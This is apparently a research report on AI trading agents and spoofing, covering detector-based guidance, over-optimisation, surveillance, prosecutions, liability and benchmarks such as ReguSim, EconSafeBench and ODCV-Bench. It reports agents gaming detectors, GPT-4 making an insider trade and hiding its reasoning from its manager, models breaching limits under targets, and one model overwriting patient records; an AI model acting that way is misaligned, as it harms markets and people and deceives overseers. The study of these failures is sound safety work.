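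Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, moved to 25 commercial adventure games from the 1980s and labelled immoral actions in their source code. They changed the agent's values by subtraction:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

where $f(a)$ is a classifier's immorality score, $\tau$ is a threshold and $\gamma$ is 10. This lowers a flagged action's value by 10 whether the value was positive or negative. They compared it with reward shaping, which subtracted 0.5 from the reward for a flagged action, and tested both with a learned classifier and with the true labels.

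| Guidance | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping, classifier | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Subtracting from values, classifier | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward shaping, true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Subtracting from values, true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |

When the true labels were used, subtracting a penalty from the action values nearly eliminated immoral actions. Most of the immoral actions that remained with the classifier therefore came from its mistakes, and a better detector would have helped more than a better formula. Hendrycks and colleagues note that one advantage of reward shaping is that it can take an action's consequences into account. Guidance barely reduced the agents' performance here, but they completed less than 4% of each game and may have stopped long before reaching the hard choices.

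*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent for these games that used a language model to remove harmful actions from its options. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023) has 134 text games, with labels for deception, manipulation, stealing and other violations. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested several agents on ten of the MACHIAVELLI games.

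| Agent | Share of available points | Violations (random agent = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0% | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7% | 162 |
| Classifier penalty during training | 27.7% | 106 |
| Classifier given half the weight after training | 15.6% | 100 |
| Classifier alone | 11.9% | 95 |

Training for points increased violations by 62%, and a penalty during training removed about nine-tenths of that increase while reducing points by only 7%. Mujtaba and colleagues favour adding the detector after training, which avoids retraining the agent and reduced violations slightly further. But the resulting agent lost nearly half its points and did little better than a random one. For a trading firm, the penalty during training looks like the better choice, provided that the detector stays accurate while the agent trains against it.

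### Over-optimisation of a learned score

A detector's test accuracy is measured on conduct from before training, and training changes how the agent behaves. As with an incomplete cost signal, the agent moves towards whatever the detector misses, so a detector that recognises 99% of the ways to spoof could still miss all of the agent's spoofing. This can happen even if the agent knows nothing about the detector.

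Researchers call this over-optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes how Gao and colleagues measured it in 2023 in language models trained against a learned reward. The true quality of the answers at first rose along with the learned score, but after a certain amount of training it stalled or fell.

Aouad and colleagues work out how the limit depends on the data behind the score. Suppose a reward model learns from $M$ comparisons between pairs of answers, and training may move the policy a distance of at most $K$ from where it started, measured by the KL divergence. The gain in true quality is then at most

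$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among answers and $p$ is the chance that an answer is relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 1$, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ and a million allow 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 38%, and training past it risks making the answers worse. The formula is about comparisons of text, so the numbers don't carry over to a spoofing detector. The diminishing returns probably do.

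In several recent experiments, a model's training score rose while its actual performance fell. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a language model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. They could compute exactly which facts mattered, but in some runs they used a flawed checker that did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model began listing far more facts than necessary, and its score from the flawed checker reached 0.94 while its true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.87. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's learned reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points.

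A flawed score doesn't always do this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every answer, which still ranks the answers correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues also found that some imperfect checkers, including a language model acting as judge, did no harm.

This suggests a test a firm can run before training. Arunkumar and colleagues take pairs of examples whose true quality they know and count how often the checker prefers the worse one, with ties counting as half. The flawed checker was wrong 21% of the time. For spoofing, the pairs could include two order sequences that are identical except that one has a small genuine bid where the other has a large bait order. Byrd's detector would do no better than chance on those pairs, because it ignores order size.

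### Ensembles, retraining and held-out detectors

Byrd acknowledges that guidance can only inhibit what the detector recognises, and recommends using several detectors together. If three detectors each missed 10% of spoofs independently, only one spoof in a thousand would escape all three. But if each also wrongly flagged 3% of honest conduct, together they would flag almost 9% of it.

The detectors' misses are unlikely to be independent. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier work in which cautious averaging of several reward models reduced over-optimisation considerably, especially when the models had been trained separately from the beginning. But all the models shared some failures. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training was smoother with a group of evaluators than with one, but the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems eventually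 collapsed in the same way with both. Three detectors trained on the same hand-coded spoofer would probably miss mostly the same cases, so varying the source of examples matters more than varying the network design.

A firm can also retrain the detector on the agent's latest conduct, but someone has to label that conduct correctly, which is difficult when the worry is that the detector no longer recognises it. According to *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), training a policy and its reward model against each other makes training harder to stabilise, because the target keeps changing. The paper recommends a reward model that is deliberately pessimistic about doubtful answers, but adds that too much pessimism rules out good policies. A detector that flagged cancellations too readily would likewise teach an agent not to make markets.

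Another option is to keep one detector out of training and use it only to check the result. In one run, Jiang and colleagues trained the coding model against a simple text detector. By step 240, that detector scored most cheating solutions as cleaner than honest ones, and 46% of passing solutions were cheats. A different detector, not used in training, still flagged 96% of the cheats. Hochberg adds that the held-out detector must fail in different cases from the one used in training, or both will miss the same misconduct.

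Holding a detector out of training works only once or twice, because if the firm keeps adjusting the agent until it passes, the detector has become part of the training too. Measures that don't depend on recognising a pattern, such as other traders' losses or the gain from the price response, would be useful alongside the detector. In Byrd's experiment, the losses were the first sign that the low scores might be misleading.

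Even an accurate detector can miss spoofing if it examines the wrong set of orders. Byrd's detector examines one agent's actions at a time, but a large firm may run several agents through different brokers. Warlick found that agents that shared their planned trades could stay profitable while greatly increasing the computation needed to detect spoofing, since the detector would have to examine every possible group of accounts, and 20 accounts form more than a million groups. A firm that trains its own agents knows which of them share information, so it can run the detector on their combined orders.

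## Audits and surveillance after the trade

A firm can run one detector over the orders of all its own agents, but only exchanges and regulators can examine the orders of many firms together. They usually do so after the trade, too late to protect the first victims. By then, however, they have information that is unavailable to a pre-trade check, such as whether the trader cancelled an order and what else the trader bought or sold while it was open.

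### From order records to suspects

Surveillance begins by linking orders to the person or firm that placed them. A trader can place bait orders through one broker and sell through another, and an exchange sees only the orders on its own market. In the United States, a database called the Consolidated Audit Trail joins order records across stock and options exchanges, but it does not cover futures.

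Programs then search the linked records for suspicious patterns. A simple rule might flag any account that sells while it has large bids open and cancels most of those bids within a few seconds. The records are too numerous to search by hand, since crude oil futures on one American exchange group produced about 9.4 billion order messages in one year.

Researchers have gradually moved from hand-written rules to learned detectors. According to *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), many of these detectors look for anomalies at a single price level and can overlook manipulation spread over several. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (2024) uses weak supervision, or training on rough labels that are easy to produce, because confirmed examples of spoofing are scarce.

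Finally, analysts review the alerts, ask firms for explanations and refer some cases to enforcement lawyers. They need to know why the program flagged an account. *An Explainable Market Integrity Monitoring System with Multi-Source Attention Signals* (2026) points out that learned detectors may be accurate but often do little to explain their alerts.

### How prosecutors proved intent

In the best-known American cases, prosecutors combined order records with evidence of what people had said, written or asked a programmer to build.

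| Case | Conduct | Outcome | Evidence besides order records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Coscia | 2011 | Convicted in 2015, sentenced in 2016 | Program design, programmer's testimony |
| Navinder Sarao | From 2009 | Arrested in 2015, pleaded guilty in 2016, sentenced in 2020 | Emails to programmers |
| J.P. Morgan | 2008–2016 | Bank settled in 2020, two traders convicted in 2022 | Former colleagues' testimony, chat messages |

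About 36% of Coscia's small orders on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones. The programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as a decoy. The program also cancelled the large orders if any part of them traded, which makes little sense for someone who wants to buy. Coscia received a three-year sentence, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016).

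Sarao traded stock-index futures from his parents' house in London. He commissioned software that kept large sell orders a few price levels away from the best offer and moved them as the market moved. He was using it on 6 May 2010, the day of the "flash crash", when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The police arrested him almost five years later.

J.P. Morgan's $920.2 million settlement made up over 70% of all American sanctions for spoofing in futures up to May 2021, according to Vega Economics (2021), a consultancy. Jurors later convicted two of the bank's former precious-metals traders, Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak. CRA's *Layered Orders* (2022) explains that prosecutors accused them mainly of layering, in which a trader places several orders instead of one conspicuously large one. A rule that flagged only single large orders would have missed layering.

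Order statistics can also help the defence. A jury acquitted Andre Flotron, a former UBS trader, in 2018. According to another Vega Economics article on such trials, an expert witness testified that Flotron had filled more orders than a spoofer would have, and that another trader, Chan, had cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate.

A learned policy would leave order records but probably no emails or instructions to a programmer, so investigators would have to examine its reward, training records and value estimates instead. A prosecutor could show that the large orders almost never traded, as in the Coscia case, but would have nobody to testify about their purpose.

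Prosecutions are also rare. Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law* counted 15 criminal cases against 20 people for spoofing in derivatives since the American ban took effect in 2011, and 61 civil actions by the CFTC.

### Detectors tested on real orders

Researchers can use prosecuted cases to build and test detectors. Fabre and Challet cite Do and Putniņš (2023) as an example. Using these cases avoids one weakness of Byrd's detector, which learned from a single hand-coded spoofer. But they include only traders who were caught, often with the help of incriminating messages. A detector could recognise all of them and still miss an unfamiliar strategy that a program had learned.

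It is also unclear which records to treat as lawful. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026) tests its detector on dates named in enforcement cases and treats all other days as unverified. This is sensible because an unprosecuted day may still contain manipulation, but it means nobody can calculate a reliable false-alert rate from the results.

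Fabre and Challet's own method needs no labelled cases. They trained a neural network on Bitcoin and Ether orders from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to predict how the price would move over the next second. Each earlier limit order contributes to the network's inputs with the weight

$$v\,e^{-\beta t}\,e^{-\eta\delta}$$

where $v$ is the order's size, $t$ its age and $\delta$ its distance from the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask. The network receives sums of these weights for several values of $\beta$ and $\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, an order 10 basis points from the midpoint counts 37% as much as one at the midpoint. With $\eta = 1$, it counts for almost nothing. The network can therefore learn how far away an order can be and still affect the price.

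The program then estimates a spoofer's expected gain from posting each new order. Distance matters because spoofers usually place bait orders behind the best price, where the volume balance that Cartea and colleagues used would not count them.

This method identifies opportunities to spoof. A regulator who treated each one as an alert would have to investigate 31% of large orders, the share that Fabre and Challet found could have spoofed the market. The score would be more useful for deciding which alerts from another detector to review first.

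### Why most alerts are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alerts when offences are rare. Suppose it catches 99% of offending sessions, wrongly flags 1% of lawful ones, and one session in a thousand contains an offence. In 100,000 sessions, it catches 99 of the 100 offences but also flags 999 lawful sessions. The chance that an alert is correct is

$$\Pr(\text{offence} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 9\%$$

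At this base rate, only about 3% of alerts from Nandi and colleagues' learned detector would be correct, because its false-alert rate is 3%. For half of the alerts to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Catching the last 1% of offences would make almost no difference to the share of alerts that are correct.

A second alert on the same account strengthens the evidence of spoofing, but less so when false alerts are correlated, as they often are. If false alerts were independent and a spoofer offended in every session, a second alert would raise the probability that the account was spoofing from 9% to 91%. In Nandi and colleagues' simulations, however, the written rules flagged one lawful market maker in almost every session because it replaced its quotes so often. An analyst who treated those alerts as independent would have been almost certain that it was guilty.

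### Language models as monitors in ReguSim

Language models could take over some of the analysts' work, since they can read both the rules and the order records. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2026) tested four models as traders and then as monitors: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Each trader started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. The price jumped by about 15% on the fourth day and fell by about 15% on the seventh, which tested rules that halt trading after large moves. Other rules limited borrowing, banned short selling (selling borrowed shares) or prevented traders from selling shares on the day they bought them. A program checked every order and recorded those it rejected, so the researchers could see what the models attempted as well as what they achieved.

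| Trader | Orders rejected | Decisions that led to a trade | Sessions with no orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 15.6% | 42.5% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 38.0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 26.2% | 17.2% |

GPT-6 Astra appears to be the most compliant because it often didn't trade, and the average rejection rates count a session without orders as having no rejections. Without those sessions, the rates are about 15% for GPT-6 Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 23% for Kimi K3. DeepSeek completed too few sessions for a comparable estimate.

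The program rejected some orders because the trader lacked the cash or shares to complete them, not because they breached a market rule. Models told to be aggressive had more rejections than those told to be conservative. For GPT-6 Astra, the rejection rates were 14.6% and 3.2%, respectively, although the two groups faced different random prices.

A model can break a rule even when it has the information needed to follow it. An older DeepSeek model wrote that the price had risen 15.4%, well beyond the 10% limit, then tried to sell 900 shares and wrote that the order complied with all the rules.

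The rules in the trading experiment are much simpler than a ban on spoofing, because a program could check each order against prices and account balances. The traders' orders also never moved the price, so spoof orders would have earned nothing. The experiment therefore shows how reliably the models follow explicit limits, but not whether they would learn to manipulate a market.

The monitoring experiment covered manipulation, using artificial records. Each monitor saw one marked record with up to four neighbouring records on either side and had to decide whether it belonged to a manipulative pattern. Half of the 900 marked records belonged to one. The patterns included spoofing, pump-and-dump and wash trading, in which a trader buys and sells to create a false appearance of activity.

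The main measure was F1, which combines precision, the share of alerts that are correct, with recall, the share of offences found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Luo and colleagues gave the traders names that revealed their roles in some tests and neutral names in others. The last four columns below are for the tests with neutral names.

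| Monitor | F1, telling names | F1, neutral names | Precision | Recall | Spoofing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.6% | 60.6% | 62.6% | 70.9% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 80.6% | 62.4% | 61.6% | 76.7% | 75.9% |
| Claude Fable | 83.5% | 70.0% | 75.1% | 75.3% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.0% | 70.9% | 59.5% | 91.7% | 74.9% |
| Hand-written rules | – | 70.0% | 79.7% | 72.2% | 83.4% |
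| Supervised detector | – | 89.2% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 100% |

Replacing the revealing account names with neutral ones lowered F1 by 8 to 18 percentage points, although the orders were the same. Real manipulators don't give their accounts revealing names, so the scores with neutral names are the relevant ones. Rewording the instructions also affected F1, and one version lowered Claude Fable's score by another 8 points.

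The supervised detector was logistic regression, a simple statistical method that adds up weighted features. It used 17 features of the records given to the language models and beat every language model by at least 18 points. However, it was trained on 900 labelled examples, while the language models were given none. Those examples came from the same generator as the test, so the detector may partly have learned patterns specific to that generator.

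The detector also scored 100% on marking the close (trading near the end of a period to influence its final price), even though nobody told it when the periods ended. This strengthens the suspicion, because the artificial records probably contained some other clue. A real exchange would have few confirmed examples to learn from, and its detector would probably have a smaller advantage.

The equal split between offences and lawful records also inflates every monitor's precision. Calculated from average precision and recall, the share of lawful records flagged was about 25% for Claude Fable and about 10% for the supervised detector. If one record in a thousand were an offence, about 0.3% of Claude Fable's alerts and 0.9% of the detector's would be correct.

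Luo and colleagues then asked the models to audit 256 orders from the older DeepSeek model, half of which the trading program had rejected. The table shows how often each monitor wrongly accepted a rejected order. In the first column, the monitor saw only the order, the account and the rules. In the second, it also saw the trader's rationale. In each of the last two, it saw all of this and one further item.

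| Monitor | Order, account and rules | Trader's rationale | Instruction to check | Program's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Claude Fable accepted eight bad orders without the trader's rationale and 19 after reading it. An explicit instruction to check the order reduced the 19 to two, and Claude Fable rejected no good orders. The rationale had a statistically clear effect only on Claude Fable, and Kimi K3 made slightly fewer mistakes with it.

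All of these wrongly accepted orders broke limits on cash, holdings or borrowing, which a monitor can check by arithmetic. Spoofing is harder to monitor because the monitor may need the trader's explanation. A market maker's reason for cancelling a bid, such as a fall in the price of a related contract, is what distinguishes the market maker from a spoofer. The monitor should probably judge the orders first, then read the explanation and check it against other data.

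### When an audit changes what an agent learns

Finding an offence does not by itself change the agent that committed it. If its policy is fixed, it will do the same thing the next day. If it is still learning from trading profit, a fine paid by the firm's legal department does not affect its reward. The firm has to retrain or replace the agent, or put the audit result into the training signal.

With one step per second and a discount of 0.99 per step, a $100 penalty that arrives ten minutes after the offence is worth about 24 cents when the agent acts. Even a penalty from an audit that same evening would come far too late. The training program can avoid this by recording the agent's actions and charging the penalty at the step where the offence began. Audits suit this method because by the end of the session an auditor can see which bids the agent later cancelled.

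Rare penalties are also hard to learn from, even if they are large enough to make spoofing unprofitable on average. In the earlier example, a spoof earned 90 more than an honest trade. Suppose an audit examines one spoof in a hundred at random and imposes a penalty of 10,000. The average penalty is 100 per spoof, so a spoof earns 10 less than an honest trade on average. But an agent has a 61% chance of spoofing 50 times without being penalised, in which case it will have learned that spoofing pays. It would need about 40,000 spoofs to distinguish the average loss from chance with reasonable confidence.

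Penalizing every spoof by 100 gives the same average penalty as the random audits, without the noise. A firm can do this in a simulator, where it can audit every session at little cost. Random audits of live trading are still useful for finding agents to withdraw, but they are a poor way to teach an agent while it trades.

Withdrawing agents after an audit can also select for misconduct that the audit misses. Suppose a firm trains 100 agents, 20 of which spoof, and its audit catches 15 of the spoofers. If spoofing pays better than honest trading, the five it missed will probably be among the most profitable of the remaining 85. A firm that gives more money to its most profitable agents would then be funding the spoofers.

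### Auditing the policy itself

A firm can run the policy on situations of its choosing to see what it would do, without waiting for live trades. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, known as RTS 6, requires some of this. Firms must test trading algorithms in an environment separate from live trading before using them, and review them every year. They must also run automated surveillance for market manipulation that can replay past orders and transactions.

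In the United States, FINRA's Regulatory Notice 15-09 (2015) recommends similar practices, including testing before deployment, careful control of code changes, and communication between compliance staff and strategy developers. It is guidance on supervision and does not specify a test for learned spoofing.

In a replay, the auditor gives the policy recorded market data and notes what orders it would send. Unlike simulated traders, the recorded traders cannot react, so a replay does not show whether an order is profitable because it misleads them. But the auditor can keep the market data the same and change one fact at a time, such as how much stock the policy holds. A market maker that already holds a lot of stock should usually be less willing to buy more. If a policy posts large bids mainly when it has stock to sell, as Cartea and colleagues' market maker did, the auditor has good reason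 to suspect that the bids are bait.

A simulator with reactive traders can then test whether the bids remain worthwhile once prices stop responding to them. This test provides stronger evidence than the order records or a replay, but its reliability depends on the quality of the simulated traders.

An audit with few tests also can't rule out rare offences. If an auditor finds no offence in $n$ independent sessions, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of offending sessions is about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand at that confidence therefore takes about 3,000 clean sessions, assuming the auditor recognises every offence. The test sessions must also resemble live trading, because an agent might spoof only when the spread is wide or when a competitor's program reacts in a particular way. If the agent keeps learning after the audit, its policy changes, and the result may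 not hold for the new policy.

### The liability gap

Suppose a firm trains an agent for profit in a realistic simulator, the agent learns to post bait orders and cancel them, and nobody checks. No employee intended to cancel the orders, and perhaps none knew about them. The firm may have been reckless, but under the CFTC's guidance reckless trading is not spoofing. Thomson Reuters' *Spoofing* (2019) explains that in criminal cases prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person knowingly spoofed.

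In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman argue that a law based on intent will miss manipulation that programs learn for themselves. Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman also ran the experiment in which a trading program learned to move a financial benchmark.

Blaming the developer would be difficult too. American prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. The judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the remaining charges, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2019. Thakkar had been asked for particular features, but the developer of a learning agent might have asked it only for profit.

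If an audit shows that an agent posts bait orders and the firm keeps using it, the firm can hardly deny knowing what the orders are for. This gives firms a reason not to audit. American criminal law treats deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge, but only if the person already believed wrongdoing was highly probable, so a firm that never considered the possibility would not be covered by this rule.

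One reply is to base liability on effects, as European law partly does. The United States has also moved partly in this direction. In *Revolution in Manipulation Law*, Abrantes-Metz, Rauterberg and Verstein discuss newer CFTC rules against manipulation that lowered the standard of proof. They approve of the change but warn that such broad rules invite abuse, and they recommend statistical screens to help prevent it. In *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2018) found federal courts sharply split over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

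Judging trades by their effects is difficult mainly because lawful traders also move prices. A rule based only on the gain from the price response could penalise a patient market maker before a manipulator. An exception for legitimate reasons, like the one in European law, would protect the market maker but make the trader's purpose relevant again.

According to the National Law Review, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority may consider significant market distortion as one factor when deciding whether to prosecute. When the article was published, the United Kingdom had never criminally prosecuted anyone for spoofing.

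Another reply is to make the firm liable for poor supervision. A regulator would then ask whether the firm tested the agent, monitored its orders and acted on warnings, without establishing what the agent intended. The CFTC already requires the firms it registers to supervise their business diligently. For learned manipulation, supervision is probably a better basis for liability than intent or effect alone, because the firm controls the reward, the simulator and the policy. It also removes the advantage a firm gains by not checking whether its agent manipulates the market. It would not help the victims of a firm that took every reasonable precaution and still deployed an agent that spoofs. What counts as reasonable also depends on the available tests, which are still weak.

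Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, took a similar view of responsibility in his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024). Global Trading reported his warning that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading strategies went wrong. Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a speech titled *Principals and Agents*. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. Collusion raises much the same legal problem as spoofing if programs learn to coordinate without anyone agreeing to it.

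Other Bank officials have focused on the stability of the whole market. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was running simulations and would test for herding, in which many agents make the same trades at once. In November, the Financial Policy Committee examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

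Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". FStech reported that she also considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. This seems clearly right for an agent that sends many orders a second, so supervision would have to depend on testing and automated monitoring.

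Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, doubts that outsiders can verify an AI agent's objectives, because humans may lack the concepts the agent uses. Misaligned objectives could then be undetectable. Spoofing may be easier to audit, since an auditor doesn't need to understand how the agent represents the market to test whether it would still post a bid if the bid could not move the price. However, a regulator would need access to the agent's policy to run that test.

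## Language-model agents that can read the rules

Unlike the programs that learned to spoof in simulated markets, a language model can read a prohibition, its exceptions and the reasons for it before placing an order, but it may still break the rule. In a 2023 experiment, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated stock portfolio under pressure to perform better, then gave it a tip about an unannounced merger. According to the summary in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), GPT-4 made the illegal trade and hid its reasoning when reporting to its manager. Strong prohibitions in its instructions made deception less frequent but did not stop it.

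GPT-4 is now several generations old, and one scenario cannot show how common such behaviour is. Researchers have since tested newer models on hundreds of tasks in which breaking a rule helps the model meet a target.

### Rules that get in the way of a target

Ling and colleagues built the largest of these tests on financial decisions, EconSafeBench. Its 828 cases cover portfolio management, market making, financial advice and lending, wage setting, and online sales. The model acts through software tools, so in most cases a program can check the trade, wage or price it submitted. Another language model judges the cases that depend on wording.

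Many of the decisions come in three versions. In the first, the model has a performance target and nobody suggests breaking a rule. In the second, the user asks the model to break the rule. In the third, the user's request is legitimate, but someone else, such as a manager or client, presses the model to break the rule.

Across all cases, the eight models broke the rules in 8.5% to 40.6% of their actions. With only a target, the range was 10.1% to 29.5%. The table compares two of the rules, a limit on how much of a fund may be in one risky asset and a legal minimum wage.

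| Model | Position limit, target only | Position limit, user asks | Minimum wage, target only | Minimum wage, user asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 3% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 7% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 57% |
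| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 25% | 100% |

No model broke the position limit when the user asked it to, but two models broke it more than 90% of the time when they had only a return target. Ling and colleagues compare this to a company whose performance measure leaves out compliance. Screening only for harmful requests would miss the problem, because these cases contain none.

Models may exceed the limit partly because they overlook it, and not only because they are tempted. A request to exceed the limit draws attention to it, whereas a model pursuing a return may never compare its trade with the limit. GPT-5.4-mini's results fit this explanation, since it also kept to the limit whenever another person pressed it to go over. If models are overlooking the limit, a reminder might help, as a one-sentence conduct reminder helped one of the two models in TradeGauntlet.

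The minimum wage shows the reverse pattern. Most models paid at least the minimum when they had only a target, then paid less when the user told them to. These rates exclude cases in which the model took no action. GLM-5 did nothing in 71% of the requests to underpay, so it set an illegal wage in only 17% of all such requests.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 rounds with a memory of earlier rounds and raised the target every ten rounds. Matched control agents kept the original target. In the portfolio and wage tasks, the controls never broke the rule.

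In the portfolio task, no agent broke the position limit in the first ten rounds. When the target rose beyond what any permitted trade could achieve, the average violation rate went from zero to 87.5%. GPT-5.4, which had broken the limit in 2% of the separate cases, broke it every time. In the wage task, the final cost target was 2,200 yuan a month, below the legal minimum wage of 2,320. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 still paid the minimum, while the other five models set illegal wages in 47% to 100% of their decisions.

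A firm that tests an agent with an attainable target therefore learns little about how the agent will behave when the target is unattainable. Monitoring that relies on a gradual rise in violations may also detect the problem too late, because most of the models changed their behaviour as soon as the target changed.

### Knowing that an action is wrong

Some models break a rule and later recognise that they did. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (ODCV-Bench), Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 40 tasks with explicit ethical, legal or safety constraints. In one task, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients qualify. MiniMax M2.7 decided without evidence that the other 25 patients' test results were data-entry errors and overwrote them.

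Each task has one version that tells the agent to make sure it achieves the outcome and another that only describes the incentive. A panel of four language models scored each run, and Li and colleagues counted it as a violation when the median score indicated intentional misconduct.

| Model | Incentive only | Outcome required |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8% | 16.7% |
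| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.0% | 42.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.4% | 69.2% |
| Average of all 12 models | 29.2% | 33.5% |

The small difference between the averages suggests that an incentive can be almost as risky as an order. When Li and colleagues later asked models to judge their own runs, the models often called their conduct unethical. Just teaching them the rule would not have prevented those violations.

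Claude Opus 4.7 had no violations in 80 runs, so this kind of pressure does not inevitably cause them. But the runs covered only 40 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate on similar tasks extends to 8.8%. Newer models are not reliably better. When Li and colleagues compared models with their predecessors, violation rates had fallen in five model families and risen in four. Nineteen of the tasks concern health care and only four concern finance, so the rates are a poor estimate of how often a trading agent would break the law.

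### Numeric limits and rules that depend on context

A model can be good at following numeric limits and bad at rules that require judgement. In EconSafeBench, GLM-5 had the lowest violation rate for explicit numeric rules, at 2.7%, and the highest for privacy, at 41.7%. GPT-5.4's rates were 3.5% and 33.0%. In the privacy cases, the model has to judge whether a piece of information is appropriate for the task, so these cases are more like front-running than position limits are.

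A pre-trade check can also enforce a numeric limit regardless of the model's output, as ReguSim's trading program did. Such a check would have stopped every position-limit violation in the table.

The EconSafeBench cases closest to market manipulation involve a market maker whose employer already owns many of the shares and would benefit from a quote above fair value. When given only a goal, the models overpriced the shares in at most 13% of their actions. When someone else pressed them to overprice, three of the eight models did so at least half the time. In another group of cases, the model had to give a price target to a merger team that wanted a high valuation. Models falsified the price target in 6% to 50% of their actions without being asked to.

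Even these cases are simpler than a real prohibition on manipulation, because the benchmark can compare a quote with a known fair value, whereas a real market has no agreed fair value. Ling and colleagues do not test spoofing.

Giving a model the text of the law does not necessarily help it apply the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 600 ordinary requests that an agent could carry out lawfully or unlawfully under European law, in areas including data protection, competition and consumer protection. The models acted lawfully in 38.1% to 55.3% of the runs that counted. Adding the relevant legal articles to the instructions for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and telling it to comply made a negligible difference.

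A concrete instruction works much better. Okamoto and colleagues had 12 models choose a supplier for an office purchase. When the instructions said that state regulation required certified suppliers for purchases over $1,000, ten complied every time, although the cheapest certified supplier cost almost twice as much as the cheapest uncertified one. A compliance team can sometimes turn a law into an instruction like this. For spoofing, the closest equivalent is "do not place an order you intend to cancel", but the model still has to recognise that intention in its own plan.

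### When breaking a rule costs money

Telling a model about a fine can make it less likely to comply. In the purchasing experiment, the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so complying cost an extra $2,400. Okamoto and colleagues then told the model that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. A buyer who cared only about money would break the rule, because the fine was no larger than the saving and was unlikely to be imposed.

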